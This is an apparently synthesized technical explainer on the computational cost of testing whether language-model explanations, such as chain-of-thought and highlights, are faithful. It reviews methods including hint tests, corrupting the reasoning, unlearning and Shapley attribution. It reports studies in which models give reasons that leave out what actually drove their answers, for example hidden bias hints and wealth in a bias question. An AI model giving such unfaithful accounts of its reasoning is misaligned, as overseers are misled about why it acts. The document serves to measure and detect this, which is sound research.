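# The computational cost of testing whether model explanations are faithful

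## What do these tests check, and what does one run of the model cost?

A large language model is a neural network that computes, for any piece of text, a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word). It produces text by picking one token after another. To explain why a model gave a particular output, people can ask it to write out its reasons, or they can compute which words of the prompt or which internal parts of the network mattered most. A faithfulness test checks whether such an explanation reflects the computation that produced the output.

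All of these tests take computing time, because the tester has to rerun the model with something changed or trace influence backwards through a run. This time is negligible for one short answer from a small model. It matters when the model has billions of parameters (the numbers that training sets), when the response runs to thousands of tokens, or when a researcher wants to test every internal part separately. The total computation is the amount for one run times the number of runs. A short formula gives the amount for one run, and the number of runs ranges from two to millions, depending on the test.

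### Faithfulness and plausibility

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) gives the generally used definition of a faithful interpretation, one that "accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction". The paper distinguishes faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation. An explanation can have either property without the other. The paper's worst case is a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a plausible but unfaithful explanation, and believes the explanation gives the model's real reasons.

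An explanation can also be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would do better with this system because the highlighted punctuation would warn them of wrong answers, but the highlights have no connection to how the model decided.

Their argument implies that human judges cannot measure faithfulness. People who already understood the model's reasoning would not need the explanation, so their ratings capture only plausibility. They also rule out scoring explanations against human-made correct answers, since a good explanation should account for the model's mistakes too. The evidence must therefore come from the model itself, so faithfulness tests require computation, while plausibility tests require annotators' time.

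Jacovi and Goldberg also object to treating faithfulness as a yes-or-no property. An explanation is shorter than the computation it describes, so it loses information, and a determined critic can always find an input on which the two differ. They call for assessing degrees of faithfulness for particular models, tasks or regions of input. Estimating a degree usually takes more measurements than finding a single counterexample.

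### The explanations under test

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, a doctoral thesis (Sun, 2026), describes three forms of explanation with one fact-checking example. The model has to use a passage of evidence to judge the claim that the Rodney King riots took place in the most populous county in the USA. A highlight explanation gives each input token an importance score, and the top tokens might be "Rodney", "California" and "USA". A natural language explanation is a free-text reason, for instance that the evidence places the riots in Los Angeles County. Chain-of-thought reasoning is also free text, but the model writes it step by step before answering.

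How a tester checks an explanation depends on whether the model writes it before or after the answer. An explanation written afterwards cannot have influenced the answer, so the tester has to change the prompt and see whether the explanation accounts for the effect. Chain-of-thought text is part of the input from which the model computes its answer, so the tester can change the reasoning directly and see what happens to the answer. The reasoning does not necessarily influence the answer, though, and Sun notes that a coherent reasoning trace may be a rationalisation after the fact.

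Circuits are a fourth kind of explanation, and they describe the inside of the network. Most language models are transformers, which consist of a stack of layers. Each layer has attention heads, which move information between token positions, and a feed-forward block of neurons, which processes each position separately. A circuit is a subset of these components and their connections that researchers claim carries out some behaviour. They test the claim by changing activations, the numbers that the components pass to one another during a run.

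Highlights assume that some parts of the input matter more than others and that their contributions are independent, an assumption Jacovi and Goldberg state but do not endorse. Under this assumption, a set of highlights can be tested by erasure. Deleting the highest-scoring tokens should change the model's decision, while deleting the lowest-scoring tokens should not.

### What a passed test is worth

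*On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (Parcalabescu and Frank, 2023) illustrates a test of chain-of-thought reasoning with a small example. A model is asked for 3 factorial, reasons that 1×2×3 = 6, and answers 6. The tester changes the reasoning to 1×2×3 = 8 and asks for the final answer again. If the model still answers 6, the mistake didn't affect its answer, and the test counts the reasoning as unfaithful.

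In Parcalabescu and Frank's view, such a test measures self-consistency rather than faithfulness, because it compares only outputs and doesn't examine the computation between them. They include their own method in this criticism. Consistency is necessary for faithfulness but doesn't prove it, because a model could produce matching answers and explanations through separate internal pathways. The criticism is strong for tests on text and weaker for tests that change activations, although Sun points out that agreement with a few selected internal signals may also capture only part of the computation.

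*A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) tested how often seven metrics prefer the more faithful of two explanations, using pairs built so that the more faithful one was known. The researchers edited a model's knowledge so that, for example, one version treated Berlin as the capital of France and another treated London as the capital. Both versions answer "no" when asked whether Paris is the capital, but for different reasons, and each version's reason is unfaithful to the other version. All seven metrics often failed to beat a random baseline. This finding depends on the edits having changed what the model reasons from, which is hard to guarantee, and the main experiments covered two models, of 7 and 9 billion parameters. Still, it is a reason not to choose a test only because it takes the least compute.

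### Verdicts or scores, reruns or gradients

The methods in this area differ in the form of their result and, separately, in how the researcher obtains it. The result can be a verdict (this explanation passes or fails) or a set of scores (this token or component had so much influence). The researcher can obtain it by rerunning the model on changed inputs or by computing gradients, which measure how much an output would shift under a tiny change in each activation. Writers often divide the methods into "tests" and "attribution methods" as if this also settled how much compute they need, but that division mixes up the two differences.

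| | From reruns | From gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict | Insert a mistake in the reasoning and see whether the answer changes | Compute gradient scores and apply a pass mark |
| Scores | Remove or replace parts and record how far the answer's probability moves | Read off every part's gradient at once |

All four combinations are possible, but only the choice between reruns and gradients has much effect on the amount of computation. Shapley methods, like gradient methods, return attributions, a score for every input token, but each Shapley score is an average over many combinations of present and absent tokens. Exact values for p tokens would need 2ᵖ combinations. Parcalabescu and Frank instead sample 2p + 1, each of which requires another run of the model. For internal components, activation patching swaps in a component's activation from another input and reruns the model, while attribution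 patching estimates the same effects from gradients.

The form of the result, by contrast, can change without extra runs of the model. Zaman and Srivastava took 3-factorial tests, which originally returned pass or fail, and used the same reruns to measure how much the probability of the answer changed. Across their benchmark, metrics with continuous scores distinguished faithful from unfaithful explanations better than binary ones did, so a tester who keeps only the verdict discards useful information from runs already made.

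### The cost of a forward pass

A forward pass is one run of the network over a text. The network represents each token as a list of numbers, whose length is the model's width. Two kinds of work make up most of the computation in each pass, and both consist of multiplications and additions, which engineers count together as operations.

For texts of ordinary length, most of the computation is multiplication by the parameters. Each parameter is used in one multiplication and one addition for every token, so a model with P parameters needs about 2PT operations to process a text of T tokens.

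The rest is attention. In every layer, each token's query (a list of numbers standing for what this position is looking for) meets the key of every token in the text. The result decides how much of each token's value list flows to the position in question. Singh (2026), in *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall*, puts the cost for one token that attends to s others at 4 × s × (head width) per head, half for comparing queries with keys and half for adding up values. The head widths sum to the model's width d. Summing over all T tokens and L layers gives 4LdT². *LEAP-LLM* (2026), a paper on interpreting electrocardiograms with language models, has the whole formula:

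operations ≈ 2PT + 4LdT² + 2dV

The last term is the compute needed to convert one position's final activations into next-token probabilities, where V is the number of tokens in the vocabulary. *LEAP-LLM* excludes the embedding table and the output matrix from P. If P includes the output matrix, as a model's advertised size normally does, 2PT already covers this conversion at every position, so the last term is not needed.

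Setting the two main terms equal gives the text length at which attention costs as much as everything else:

T = P / (2Ld)

This threshold is about 30,500 tokens for a model with 8 billion parameters, 32 layers and a width of 4,096. The computation for a pass grows in proportion to the length of the text when the text is far below the threshold, but far above it, doubling the text nearly quadruples the computation. The threshold rises with model size because parameters per layer grow roughly with the square of the width. It is about 53,000 tokens for Llama-3-70B and about 98,000 for Llama-3.1-405B, based on the layer and head counts that Singh lists.

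Two independent counts support the formula. *LEAP-LLM* counts attention between every pair of tokens, although each token in a language model attends only to itself and earlier ones. *CWM* (2025), the report on a code-generation model, halves the attention term for this reason, which would double the threshold lengths above. *Compute-Constrained Data Selection* (2024) has a fuller count for Llama 2 7B, which also has 32 layers and width 4,096. For training on 4,096-token texts, its full count is 1.12 times the figure from parameters alone. The formula here gives 1.15 without the halving and 1.08 with it.

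Newer designs reduce both terms. Mixture-of-experts models send each token through only a few of many sub-networks, so P counts only the active parameters, as in *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (2026). That paper also surveys models that use sparse attention, in which a small indexer picks a limited number of earlier tokens for each new token to attend to. In the most extreme model in its table, a generation step reads 1/33 of the bytes stored per token of context. The indexer still scans the whole context, so the squared term remains, but with a much smaller constant.

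The example used throughout is a model with 8 billion parameters, 32 layers of 32 heads and width 4,096, the dimensions Singh gives for Llama-3-8B. The prompt has 500 tokens in 20 sentences, and the response, including reasoning and answer, has 2,000 tokens in 100 sentences. A forward pass over all 2,500 tokens takes 2 × 8 billion × 2,500 = 4 × 10¹³ operations for the parameters. Attention adds 3.3 × 10¹², or about 8% more.

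### Scoring, generating and reusing a prefix

Because no token can attend to later ones, one forward pass over a finished text gives the model's next-token probability at every position, just as if the model were generating the text. A tester can therefore measure how likely the model finds a fixed response in one pass, however long the response is, which is called scoring. For a 2,000-token response, adding up the logarithms of the token probabilities gives one number for the whole response, and rerunning with an altered prompt shows how much that number changes.

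When generating text, the model must choose each token before it can start on the next, so 2,000 tokens take 2,000 steps. The software caches each token's keys and values, so each step processes only the newest token and reads the earlier keys and values from memory.

Generating the response and scoring it take nearly the same number of operations. *LEAP-LLM*'s formula for generation with a cache gives about 4.2 × 10¹³ for the example, prompt included, against 4.3 × 10¹³ for scoring. Generation takes much longer, though, because each step has to fetch all the model's weights from memory to do a small amount of arithmetic, so the processor is mostly idle. Singh calculates that an Nvidia H100, a common data-centre processor, generating one response at a time runs at 1/295 of the point where its arithmetic units would be fully busy. At Singh's figures for that chip (989.5 trillion operations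 and 3.35 trillion bytes a second), scoring the example takes about 0.04 seconds at best, while generating the response takes at least 9.6 seconds, more than 200 times as long.

Batching narrows the gap because many responses can share each fetch of the weights, but the GPU still has to read a separate cache for each response. About 195 copies of the example fit beside the model in an H100's 80 gigabytes. With that many, the same arithmetic gives about 0.17 seconds per response, four times as long as scoring takes. Real software does not reach these speeds. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (Besta, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) makes the same comparison for training systems, where a model that grades a finished response in a single pass needs considerably less computation than the model that wrote it. The first thing to find out about a rerun in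 faithfulness testing is therefore whether it needs new text or only new probabilities for existing text.

The cache can also save work when two inputs begin with the same tokens. The software can keep the keys and values for those tokens and start the second run at the first difference. This technique, called prefix caching, doesn't change the model's output, as Singh notes. *Tutti* (2026), a paper on storing such caches on solid-state drives, puts the saving at up to about 90% of the cost per token. By Singh's table, the example's cache takes 0.13 megabytes per token, or about a third of a gigabyte for all 2,500 tokens.

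The cache saves more computation the later an edit falls in the text, and it saves very little for edits near the start of the prompt. Suppose a researcher alters each of the 100 response sentences in turn, leaves the later text as it was, and scores from the alteration onwards. The average rerun covers 1,010 tokens, 40% of the full length. If the researcher alters each of the 20 prompt sentences instead, the average rerun covers about 2,260 tokens and the cache saves under 10%.

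### The cost of a backward pass

A backward pass follows a forward pass and runs through the same network in reverse, from one chosen output number, the target, to every activation that fed into it. It computes the gradient of the target with respect to all those activations at once. Gradients are attractive because one backward pass covers every token and component, but each pass handles only one target. The log-probability of the whole response is one target, although it is a sum of 2,000 terms. Separate explanations for ten of the response's tokens would take ten backward passes, though they could share one forward pass.

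People who train models usually count a backward pass as twice the computation of a forward pass. EleutherAI's *transformer math*, a widely used guide, gives 2PD operations for a forward pass over D tokens through a model with P parameters, and 4PD for the backward pass. The backward pass takes twice as many because training needs two gradients from each layer. *TESSERA v2* (2026), a paper on a model of satellite imagery, counts them separately. For a layer with n parameters, the forward pass takes 2n operations per token. The backward pass takes 2n to pass the gradient on to the layer's input and another 2n to compute the gradient for the weights, which training uses to update them. *TESSERA v2*'s count agreed to within 2% with the operation counter in PyTorch, a standard machine-learning library. Its sequences were at most 16 steps long, so the agreement tests the parameter term but not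 attention.

An attribution only needs the gradients of activations. A researcher who switches the weight gradients off saves half the parameter term. Attention's share stays the same either way: its products multiply activations by activations, with no weights involved, and the reverse sweep needs gradients for both factors. That part always costs twice its forward price. For the example:

| Pass over 2,500 tokens | Parameter term | Attention term | Total operations | Relative to a forward pass |
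|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward | 2PT = 4.0 × 10¹³ | 4LdT² = 0.33 × 10¹³ | 4.3 × 10¹³ | 1 |
| Backward, activations only | 2PT = 4.0 × 10¹³ | 8LdT² = 0.66 × 10¹³ | 4.7 × 10¹³ | 1.08 |
| Backward with weight gradients | 4PT = 8.0 × 10¹³ | 8LdT² = 0.66 × 10¹³ | 8.7 × 10¹³ | 2 |

Computing a gradient, including both the forward and backward passes, takes as much compute as a little over two forward passes, or three if the software also computes unneeded weight gradients. Many published comparisons use the factor of three because it applies to training.

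A backward pass also needs more memory than a plain forward pass. In a forward pass, the software can discard each layer's activations as soon as the next layer has used them, but a backward pass needs many of them again. In the example, storing one list of 4,096 numbers per token per layer, at two bytes a number, takes 0.66 gigabytes. A Llama-type layer keeps the equivalent of roughly fourteen such lists per token, counting the feed-forward block, the queries, keys and values, and the inputs to normalisation. That makes about 9 gigabytes, on top of 16 for the weights. Software that also stores every head's full grid of attention weights needs a further 12.8 gigabytes, and that part grows with the square of the text length. Efficient attention routines recompute the grid instead. Weight gradients take another 16 gigabytes unless they are turned off.

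When memory runs out, a researcher can store the activations of only some layers and recompute the others during the backward pass. This takes up to one more forward pass, bringing the total to the equivalent of about three. Prefix caching doesn't help with gradients that reach back into the prompt, because the cache holds only keys and values and the backward pass also needs the prompt's other activations. Each such gradient requires processing all 2,500 tokens, whereas a rerun that changes only the last sentence of the response can start from the cache and process 20.

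## What does it cost to test a written explanation by editing the text?

The simplest faithfulness tests need no access to a model's internals. The tester changes some text in the prompt or in the model's written reasoning, runs the model again and compares the answers. The computation is measured here in calls, meaning requests to a model. Some calls only score text, while others generate new text. Some tests also call another model to rewrite or judge text. The counts exclude the run that produced the original answer and explanation, because every test needs it.

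### Changing the prompt

In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) gave models prompts biased towards a particular answer. In the test that later papers call biasing features, the tester adds a hint that favours one option. The explanation fails if the model switches to that option without mentioning the hint in its reasoning.

The hint test takes one new generation per question, or 2,000 tokens in the running example, because the tester needs the reasoning that the model writes when given the hint. If the answer switches, the tester must also decide whether the reasoning acknowledges the hint. A keyword search takes almost no computation, while a judge model takes one more call that processes the whole response. *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (Sun, Wang and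 colleagues, 2026) leaves this test out of its comparison of six metrics because the results depend on how the tester identifies an acknowledgement.

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025), Zaman and Srivastava retested the rejected explanations. They replaced the whole chain of thought with "..." and asked the model for the answer again. If the answer changed, the chain counted as faithful by this measure, even though it never mentioned the hint. This adds one short model call for each rejected chain.

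Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues (2023), in *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations*, insert a word into the question instead. If the word changes the model's answer and the new explanation doesn't mention it, they count the explanation as unfaithful. Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025), in *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale*, describe a model judging whether "An older man is outdoors" follows from a description of a man sweeping the ground near a building. Adding "greyish" before "building" changed Qwen 2.5 72B's answer from "neutral" (99.8%) to "entailment" (93.8%). Its new explanation cited the sweeping but didn't mention "greyish".

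Each insertion takes one generation, which produces both the answer and the explanation, and a text search then checks whether the explanation mentions the inserted word. Random insertions often produce odd sentences, so Siegel and colleagues had Qwen 2.5 72B rate them for naturalness and kept the top 5%. Qwen therefore rates about 20 candidates for each one kept, but the same filtered set can be used to test every model.

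If the model answers before it explains, a tester can avoid most of the text generation. The original test uses only the insertions that change the answer, so the tester can score the answer first and generate an explanation only if it changed. But Siegel and colleagues point out that a model can get a perfect score on this test by repeating the entire question as its explanation. They prefer to measure the correlation between how much each inserted word affects the answer and whether the explanation mentions it. This requires an explanation for every insertion, including the many that don't change the answer, so the tester can't skip any.

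### Corrupting the reasoning once

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) devised four ways to corrupt a chain of thought. Early answering cuts the reasoning short and asks for the answer. The filler test replaces the reasoning with dots, to check whether the model benefits from the extra computation that more tokens allow rather than from the content. Adding mistakes inserts an error into one sentence. Paraphrasing rewords the reasoning, to check whether the exact wording carries information that a human reader would miss.

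Early answering and the filler test need only the tested model. It reads the altered text, and the tester looks up the probability of each answer choice, which takes one forward pass. The other two tests need a helper model to write the altered text, and then the tested model continues from it.

The test works only if the model continues the reasoning from the edit. In one of Lanham and colleagues' examples, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those own at least four, so the answer is 7.2%. The helper changed 24% to 20%. The model continued from the error and got 6%, which wasn't among the options, so it picked 4.67%. If the tester had kept the original later sentences, they would still have contained the correct result.

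*Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps* (Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues, 2025) omits this step. GPT-4o mini inserts the mistake, and the tested model then gives its answer immediately. This replaces a long generation with one forward pass, but it is a different test, and results reported as "adding mistakes" may come from either one.

Sun and colleagues apply each corruption once per explanation. They count one model call for early answering, in which they cut a third of the reasoning, and one for the filler test. Adding mistakes and paraphrasing each take two calls, one to the helper model and one to the tested model.

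### Corrupting the reasoning at every step

A single corruption gives one result for the whole chain, so the tester has to repeat it at every step to find where the model settles on its answer. In their early answering test, Lanham and colleagues cut each chain after every sentence, starting from no reasoning, and recorded how often the answer matched the one from the full chain. The running example has 100 sentences, so this test takes 100 answer calls, with 0 to 99 sentences kept.

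These calls take little compute because every shortened chain is the beginning of the same text. If the software caches the full response once, each call only has to process the closing question. If that question is 20 tokens long, the 100 calls process 2,000 tokens in total, less than one pass over the example. Without the cache, they process about 150,000 tokens, or 60 passes.

| Test | Other model needed | Calls per explanation, applied once | Calls per explanation, at each of 100 steps |
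|---|---|---|---|
| Biasing features | Judge, if a keyword search won't do | 1 or 2 | Does not apply |
| Word insertion | Helper, to filter the insertions | 1 | Does not apply |
| Early answering | None | 1 | 100 |
| Filler | None | 1 | 100 |
| Adding mistakes | Helper | 2 | 200 |
| Paraphrasing | Helper | 2 | 200 |

The table counts the continuation and the final answer as one call. Because the continuations are long and the total regenerated text grows faster than the number of steps, the two tests with 200 calls take far more than twice as much compute as the two with 100.

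The filler test can be run at every step or stopped early. *On the Impact of Fine-Tuning on Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2024) turns a chain of N steps into N new chains, each with everything after a different step replaced by filler. If the answer stays the same from some step onwards, the reasoning after that step counts as unfaithful. A tester who only wants the earliest such step can work forwards and stop there, so 100 calls is the worst case.

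Lanham and colleagues tried filler strings of every length from zero up to the longest chain sampled for the question, in steps of five tokens. If the longest chain is 2,000 tokens, that takes 401 calls. The tester runs these calls only once per question, because the filler strings don't depend on any particular chain.

Lanham and colleagues summarised the early-answering results in one number per task, which is higher when the answer depends more on the reasoning. It ranged from 0.02 on easy school science questions to 0.44 on algebra word problems. Adding mistakes at every step takes far more computation and gives extra detail that is useful in some cases, but it ranked the eight tasks in almost the same order, with only one neighbouring pair swapped. Early answering, which needs no helper, was therefore nearly as good for ranking tasks.

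When they compared models of different sizes, they also limited the test "for computational reasons", running only the most extreme version of early answering, which compares the answer with full reasoning to the answer with none. This needs one additional answer per question, and it was enough to show that a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer after reasoning more often than a 175-billion-parameter one on seven of the eight tasks.

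The tests are less interchangeable as training targets. Sun and colleagues trained models to do better on one test and measured their scores on the others. Training on the adding-mistakes test made the paraphrasing score worse in 8 of 12 cases. They suggest this happens because the paraphrasing test rewards a model for keeping its answer when the text is edited, while the other three reward it for changing its answer.

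### Removing a reasoning step from the model's weights

All the tests so far share a weakness. If a tester deletes a fact from the reasoning, the model may still have that fact stored in its parameters and use it to reach the same answer. Tutek and colleagues therefore remove the information from the parameters. They take one reasoning step, train the model until that step becomes less likely, and have it answer the question again without writing out any reasoning. If the answer changes, they count the step as faithful. They then go back to the original model and repeat this for the next step.

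Sun and colleagues, who use the same method, write out the loss, the quantity that training reduces:

loss = (2/β) × log(1 + (p_new / p_old)^β) + KL(new ‖ old)

Here p_new and p_old are the probabilities that the model under training and the original model assign to the step. Their ratio starts at 1, and training pushes it down. The push weakens as the ratio falls, which keeps the training from damaging the model. With β at 0.1, the push still has about two-thirds of its original strength when the step has become a thousand times less likely. The last term measures how much the model's predictions have changed on unrelated text. Tutek and colleagues use four reasoning steps from other questions for this text. They train only one matrix in each feed-forward block, and only on content words, so that the model doesn't lose its general ability to write reasoning.

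Testing each step takes five rounds of training and one new answer, so the example's 100 steps take 100 separate training runs, with 500 rounds in total, and 100 new answers. After every round, Tutek and colleagues also ask the altered model 20 other questions from the same dataset to check that its other answers haven't changed, which adds 10,000 answers.

| Part of the test, for 100 steps | Count | Tokens in the forward passes | Cost in forward passes over the full example |
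|---|---|---|---|
| Training on the step itself | 500 rounds | 755,000 | At least 630 |
| New answer without reasoning | 100 answers | 50,000 | 20 |
| Checks on other questions | 10,000 answers | 5,000,000 | 2,000 |

These figures assume that each training text includes the question and the earlier steps, and that the other questions are as long as the example's prompt. They exclude the unrelated text in the loss. Caching between rounds doesn't help, because changing the weights changes nearly all the stored keys and values. Checking only once per step, after the last round, would reduce that row to 400 passes but could miss damage that appeared earlier.

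Tutek and colleagues' chains were much shorter, at around five steps each (they mention about 50 steps across 10 chains). Even so, running time led them to limit each dataset to at most 250 questions, and they ran a broader check of general ability on only 10 chains per model and dataset. In Sun and colleagues' timings, the test takes minutes per explanation, compared with a fraction of a second for early answering.

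Unlearning takes more compute than inserting mistakes, but it usually detects more. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on a set of science questions, unlearning changed the answer for 40% of chains, while inserting a mistake changed it for 16%. On one dataset, however, Phi-3 changed its answer after 50% of inserted mistakes but only 22% of unlearning runs. Tutek and colleagues treat their unlearning figure as a lower bound, because when the answer doesn't change, the training may have missed the relevant knowledge or the model may have had another route to the answer.

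The unlearning test also covers fewer questions than the tests that take less compute. It applies only where the model gives the same answer with and without reasoning, because otherwise the answer without reasoning is little evidence about the chain. Lanham and colleagues' least compute-intensive measure counts these same cases as signs that the reasoning made no difference. The two results are compatible, since a model may rely on the knowledge in a step without needing to write the step down. But the unlearning test can't replace early answering on hard questions, where the model needs to reason in writing. Sun and colleagues add that the unlearning test is hard to apply to mathematics and code, because suppressing a number or an operator also disrupts unrelated problems.

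Editing the text takes less compute than unlearning, so it might serve as a screen for the unlearning test. Sun and colleagues estimate that about 95% of chains that pass the unlearning test also pass tests on text, which suggests that a tester could skip unlearning for chains that fail those. Tutek and colleagues' results show that this depends on the scoring. If 40% of chains pass unlearning and only 16% pass mistake insertion, at most two-fifths of the chains that pass unlearning can also pass mistake insertion, and screening this way would discard most of the chains the tester is looking for. Tutek and colleagues required the answer to change, whereas Sun and colleagues measured the drop in its probability, which can register smaller effects.

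The one-call filler test may be a reasonable substitute for the unlearning test during training. When Sun and colleagues trained models on the filler test, the unlearning score rose about 83% as much as it did with direct training on unlearning for one dataset, and 79% as much for the other. The gains were small, around 0.04 or less on a scale from 0 to 1, and came from three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters. Needing only one call per chain matters in training because they sampled 40 chains per question and had to score each one.

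### Changing ideas and predicting answers

Inserting a random word rarely changes anything an explanation would discuss. *Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025) instead changes whole concepts, such as the gender of a job applicant. A helper model lists the concepts in a question and other values they could take, then rewrites the question with one concept removed or altered. The tested model answers the original and each rewritten question 50 times. The helper then reads the explanations and records which concepts they present as influential. An explanation is faithful to the extent that it cites the concepts that change the answers.

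One of their questions describes a rich man and a low-income man helping at a bake sale and asks which of them is generally incompetent. Its three concepts are the event, the men's tasks and their wealth. Removing or swapping each one gives six rewritten questions. Including the original, the model writes 350 responses to seven questions, and the helper has to check each response for all three concepts. If the responses were as long as those in the running example, the model would write 700,000 tokens to test its explanations of a single question.

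The calls make it possible to identify which influences an explanation leaves out, which a pass-or-fail result would not. For GPT-4o, wealth had by far the largest effect on the answer to the bake-sale question (0.64, against 0.03 for each of the others), and none of its explanations cited it. But even with 350 responses, GPT-4o's faithfulness score on this question was very uncertain, at −0.34 with a 90% interval from −0.92 to 0.28. Matton and colleagues used only 30 questions per dataset because of cost, and the intervals around their overall scores for three models on the social bias questions (0.75, 0.56 and 0.62) overlap heavily.

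Another kind of test measures whether an explanation helps someone predict what the model will do. Matton and colleagues cite work by Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) that runs this test with human readers on related questions. If a second model replaces the human reader, each related question takes three calls. The tested model answers the question, and the second model predicts that answer once with the explanation and once without it, to show how much it could have guessed anyway. Ten questions therefore take 30 calls, plus any calls to write the questions. Each prediction can be a single token, but if the tested model reasons before it answers, its ten responses add 20,000 tokens in the running example.

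### The bill for a large study

Siegel and colleagues give an unusually complete account of what a study of this kind costs. They ran the word-insertion test on 75 models: 34 pretrained models and 41 that had also been trained to follow instructions. They used three datasets and two orders (answer first or explanation first). For the instruction-trained models, they also tried prompts with and without sample explanations, and five instructions about length. That makes

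3 × 2 × (34 + 41 × 2 × 5) = 2,664 settings,

each with 20,000 insertions. The length instructions account for most of the total. They allow a measure that compares short and long explanations from the same model, but without them there would have been 696 settings.

Siegel and colleagues report about 40 GPU-hours per setting on Nvidia A100 processors and about 80,000 GPU-hours in total. All 2,664 settings at 40 hours each would take about 106,600 GPU-hours, but their total covers only models with downloadable weights. Excluding the seven commercial models and their 420 settings leaves 2,244 settings, which would still take about 89,800. Rounding could explain the remaining difference, since an average of 36 hours per setting would give about 80,000.

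The seven commercial models each used about 1 billion input tokens and 100 million output tokens, for a total of 7 billion and 700 million. Each model was tested in 60 settings, with 1.2 million insertions in all, so each insertion used roughly 830 input tokens and 80 output tokens. The explanations were therefore very short, about a twenty-fifth of the length of the response in the running example. On the A100s, an insertion took about 7 GPU-seconds on average. The total compute is large because there were about 53 million insertions.

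### Why sample size dominates

A test that corrupts the text once reads or writes it a fixed number of times, so the compute it needs grows at most in proportion to the text's length, as long as the text is short enough that attention is a small part of the computation. In the running example, cutting the last third of the response leaves about 1,830 tokens to read. Doubling the response to 4,000 tokens raises this to about 3,170, or 1.7 times as many.

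The number of samples needed grows quickly with the precision the tester wants. Estimating the share of faithful explanations to within a margin m with 95% confidence takes up to 0.25 × (1.96/m)² useful cases, so halving the margin quadruples the number. In tests that rely on the answer changing, such as word insertion and biasing features, only edits that change the answer are useful. The tester therefore has to divide the number of useful cases by the share of edits that change the answer. Siegel and colleagues found that only 1.4% of insertions changed Qwen 2.5 72B's answers on a dataset of common-sense questions.

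| Share of edits that give a useful case | Edits needed for a margin of ±10 points | Edits needed for a margin of ±5 points |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 96 | 384 |
| 10% | 960 | 3,840 |
| 1.4% | 6,860 | 27,440 |

At a rate of 1.4%, Siegel and colleagues' 20,000 insertions give about 280 useful cases and a margin of error of about 6 points. The true margin is wider because the dataset has only 999 questions, and insertions into the same question tend to have similar effects. Siegel and colleagues allowed for this by resampling whole questions when calculating their confidence intervals.

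Random variation in the model's output can multiply the number of calls again. Lanham and colleagues sampled 100 chains per question, and Matton and colleagues 50 responses. With an average of four sentences per chain, Lanham and colleagues' early-answering test takes about 400 calls per question. With the running example's 100 sentences, it would take 10,000. Siegel and colleagues needed only one response per edit because they always took the model's most likely next token. Their results describe only that response, though, and a model in normal use may give a different answer and explanation each time.

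Matton and colleagues used a statistical model to reduce the number of samples needed. They assumed that similar concepts have effects of similar size across a dataset, so evidence from one question improves the estimates for the others. In their checks, the results were fairly stable with 15 or more questions. The saving depends on that assumption, which is most likely to mislead when a concept matters in only one question.

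## How does the cost of scoring every prompt token grow with the prompt?

The tests so far mostly change one thing in a text and check the answer. Attribution instead scores every part of the prompt, which can be a token, a sentence or a longer passage. For most methods, the number of reruns depends on the number of parts, n. Each rerun computes the log-probability of the response the model already gave, so it doesn't generate any text.

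### Removing one part at a time

In leave-one-out, the researcher removes one part of the prompt, scores the original response again and records how far its log-probability falls. Repeating this for each of the n parts takes n reruns, so the running example needs 20 to score its sentences or 500 to score its tokens.

Each rerun also reads the rest of the prompt. The 500 token-level reruns read 500 × 499 = 249,500 prompt tokens, roughly the square of the prompt length. They also read the 2,000-token response 500 times, which brings the total to about 1.25 million tokens. Doubling the prompt to 1,000 tokens makes the total 2.4 times as large, and this factor approaches four once the prompt is much longer than the response. For prompts far beyond the 30,500-token threshold, attention accounts for most of the computation in each pass, and the total computation grows with the cube of the prompt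 length.

The computation needed to score passages of fixed length also grows quadratically with prompt length. With n passages of L tokens each, the reruns process about n²L tokens. Prefix caching saves at most half of this.

In *TracLLM*, Wang, Zou and colleagues (2025) timed several attribution methods on long documents with Llama 3.1 8B, splitting each document into 100-word passages. Leave-one-out took 192 seconds per output on MuSiQue, a set of questions about Wikipedia text averaging 11,214 words, and 464 seconds on NarrativeQA, whose stories average 18,409 words. The NarrativeQA texts are 1.64 times as long and took 2.4 times as much time. Exactly quadratic growth would give 2.7 times. The researchers also scored each passage by giving the model that passage alone. This takes the same number of runs, but each run reads about 100 words of context instead of the whole document. It took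 4.2 seconds on MuSiQue and 5.4 seconds on NarrativeQA.

Both methods miss some influences. Suppose a prompt contains a sentence giving the release date of a television series and also a planted instruction to output that date. Removing either one changes little because the model can still get the answer from the other, so leave-one-out gives both a score near zero. Scoring each passage alone fails when the answer depends on combining passages. If one passage states that Alice is taller than Bob and another that Bob is taller than Charlie, neither alone supports the answer that Alice is taller than Charlie.

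### Shapley values

Shapley values handle both cases by measuring each part in the company of different sets of other parts. Let v(R) be the probability of the response when the prompt contains only the parts in R. The Shapley value of part i is

φᵢ = Σ [|R|! × (n − |R| − 1)! / n!] × [v(R ∪ {i}) − v(R)]

where the sum runs over every set R that leaves out i. The weights make this the average gain from adding part i, taken over all the orders in which someone could add the parts one by one. In the height example, whichever passage comes second completes the argument and gets the whole gain, so each passage averages half. With the two sources for the release date, whichever comes first gets the gain, and again each averages half.

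Computing exact values takes 2ⁿ runs for n sentences or tokens. The example's 20 sentences need 1,048,576 runs, or about 11 hours on an H100 at its peak speed, and 500 tokens would need about 3 × 10¹⁵⁰.

In practice, researchers sample random orders, adding the parts one at a time and scoring the response after each addition. One order takes about n runs and gives every part one measurement. Because the prompt is half complete on average, one order reads about half as many prompt tokens as leave-one-out. Five orders should therefore take 2.5 times as long as leave-one-out, or 480 seconds on MuSiQue, which is close to the 456 seconds Wang and colleagues measured.

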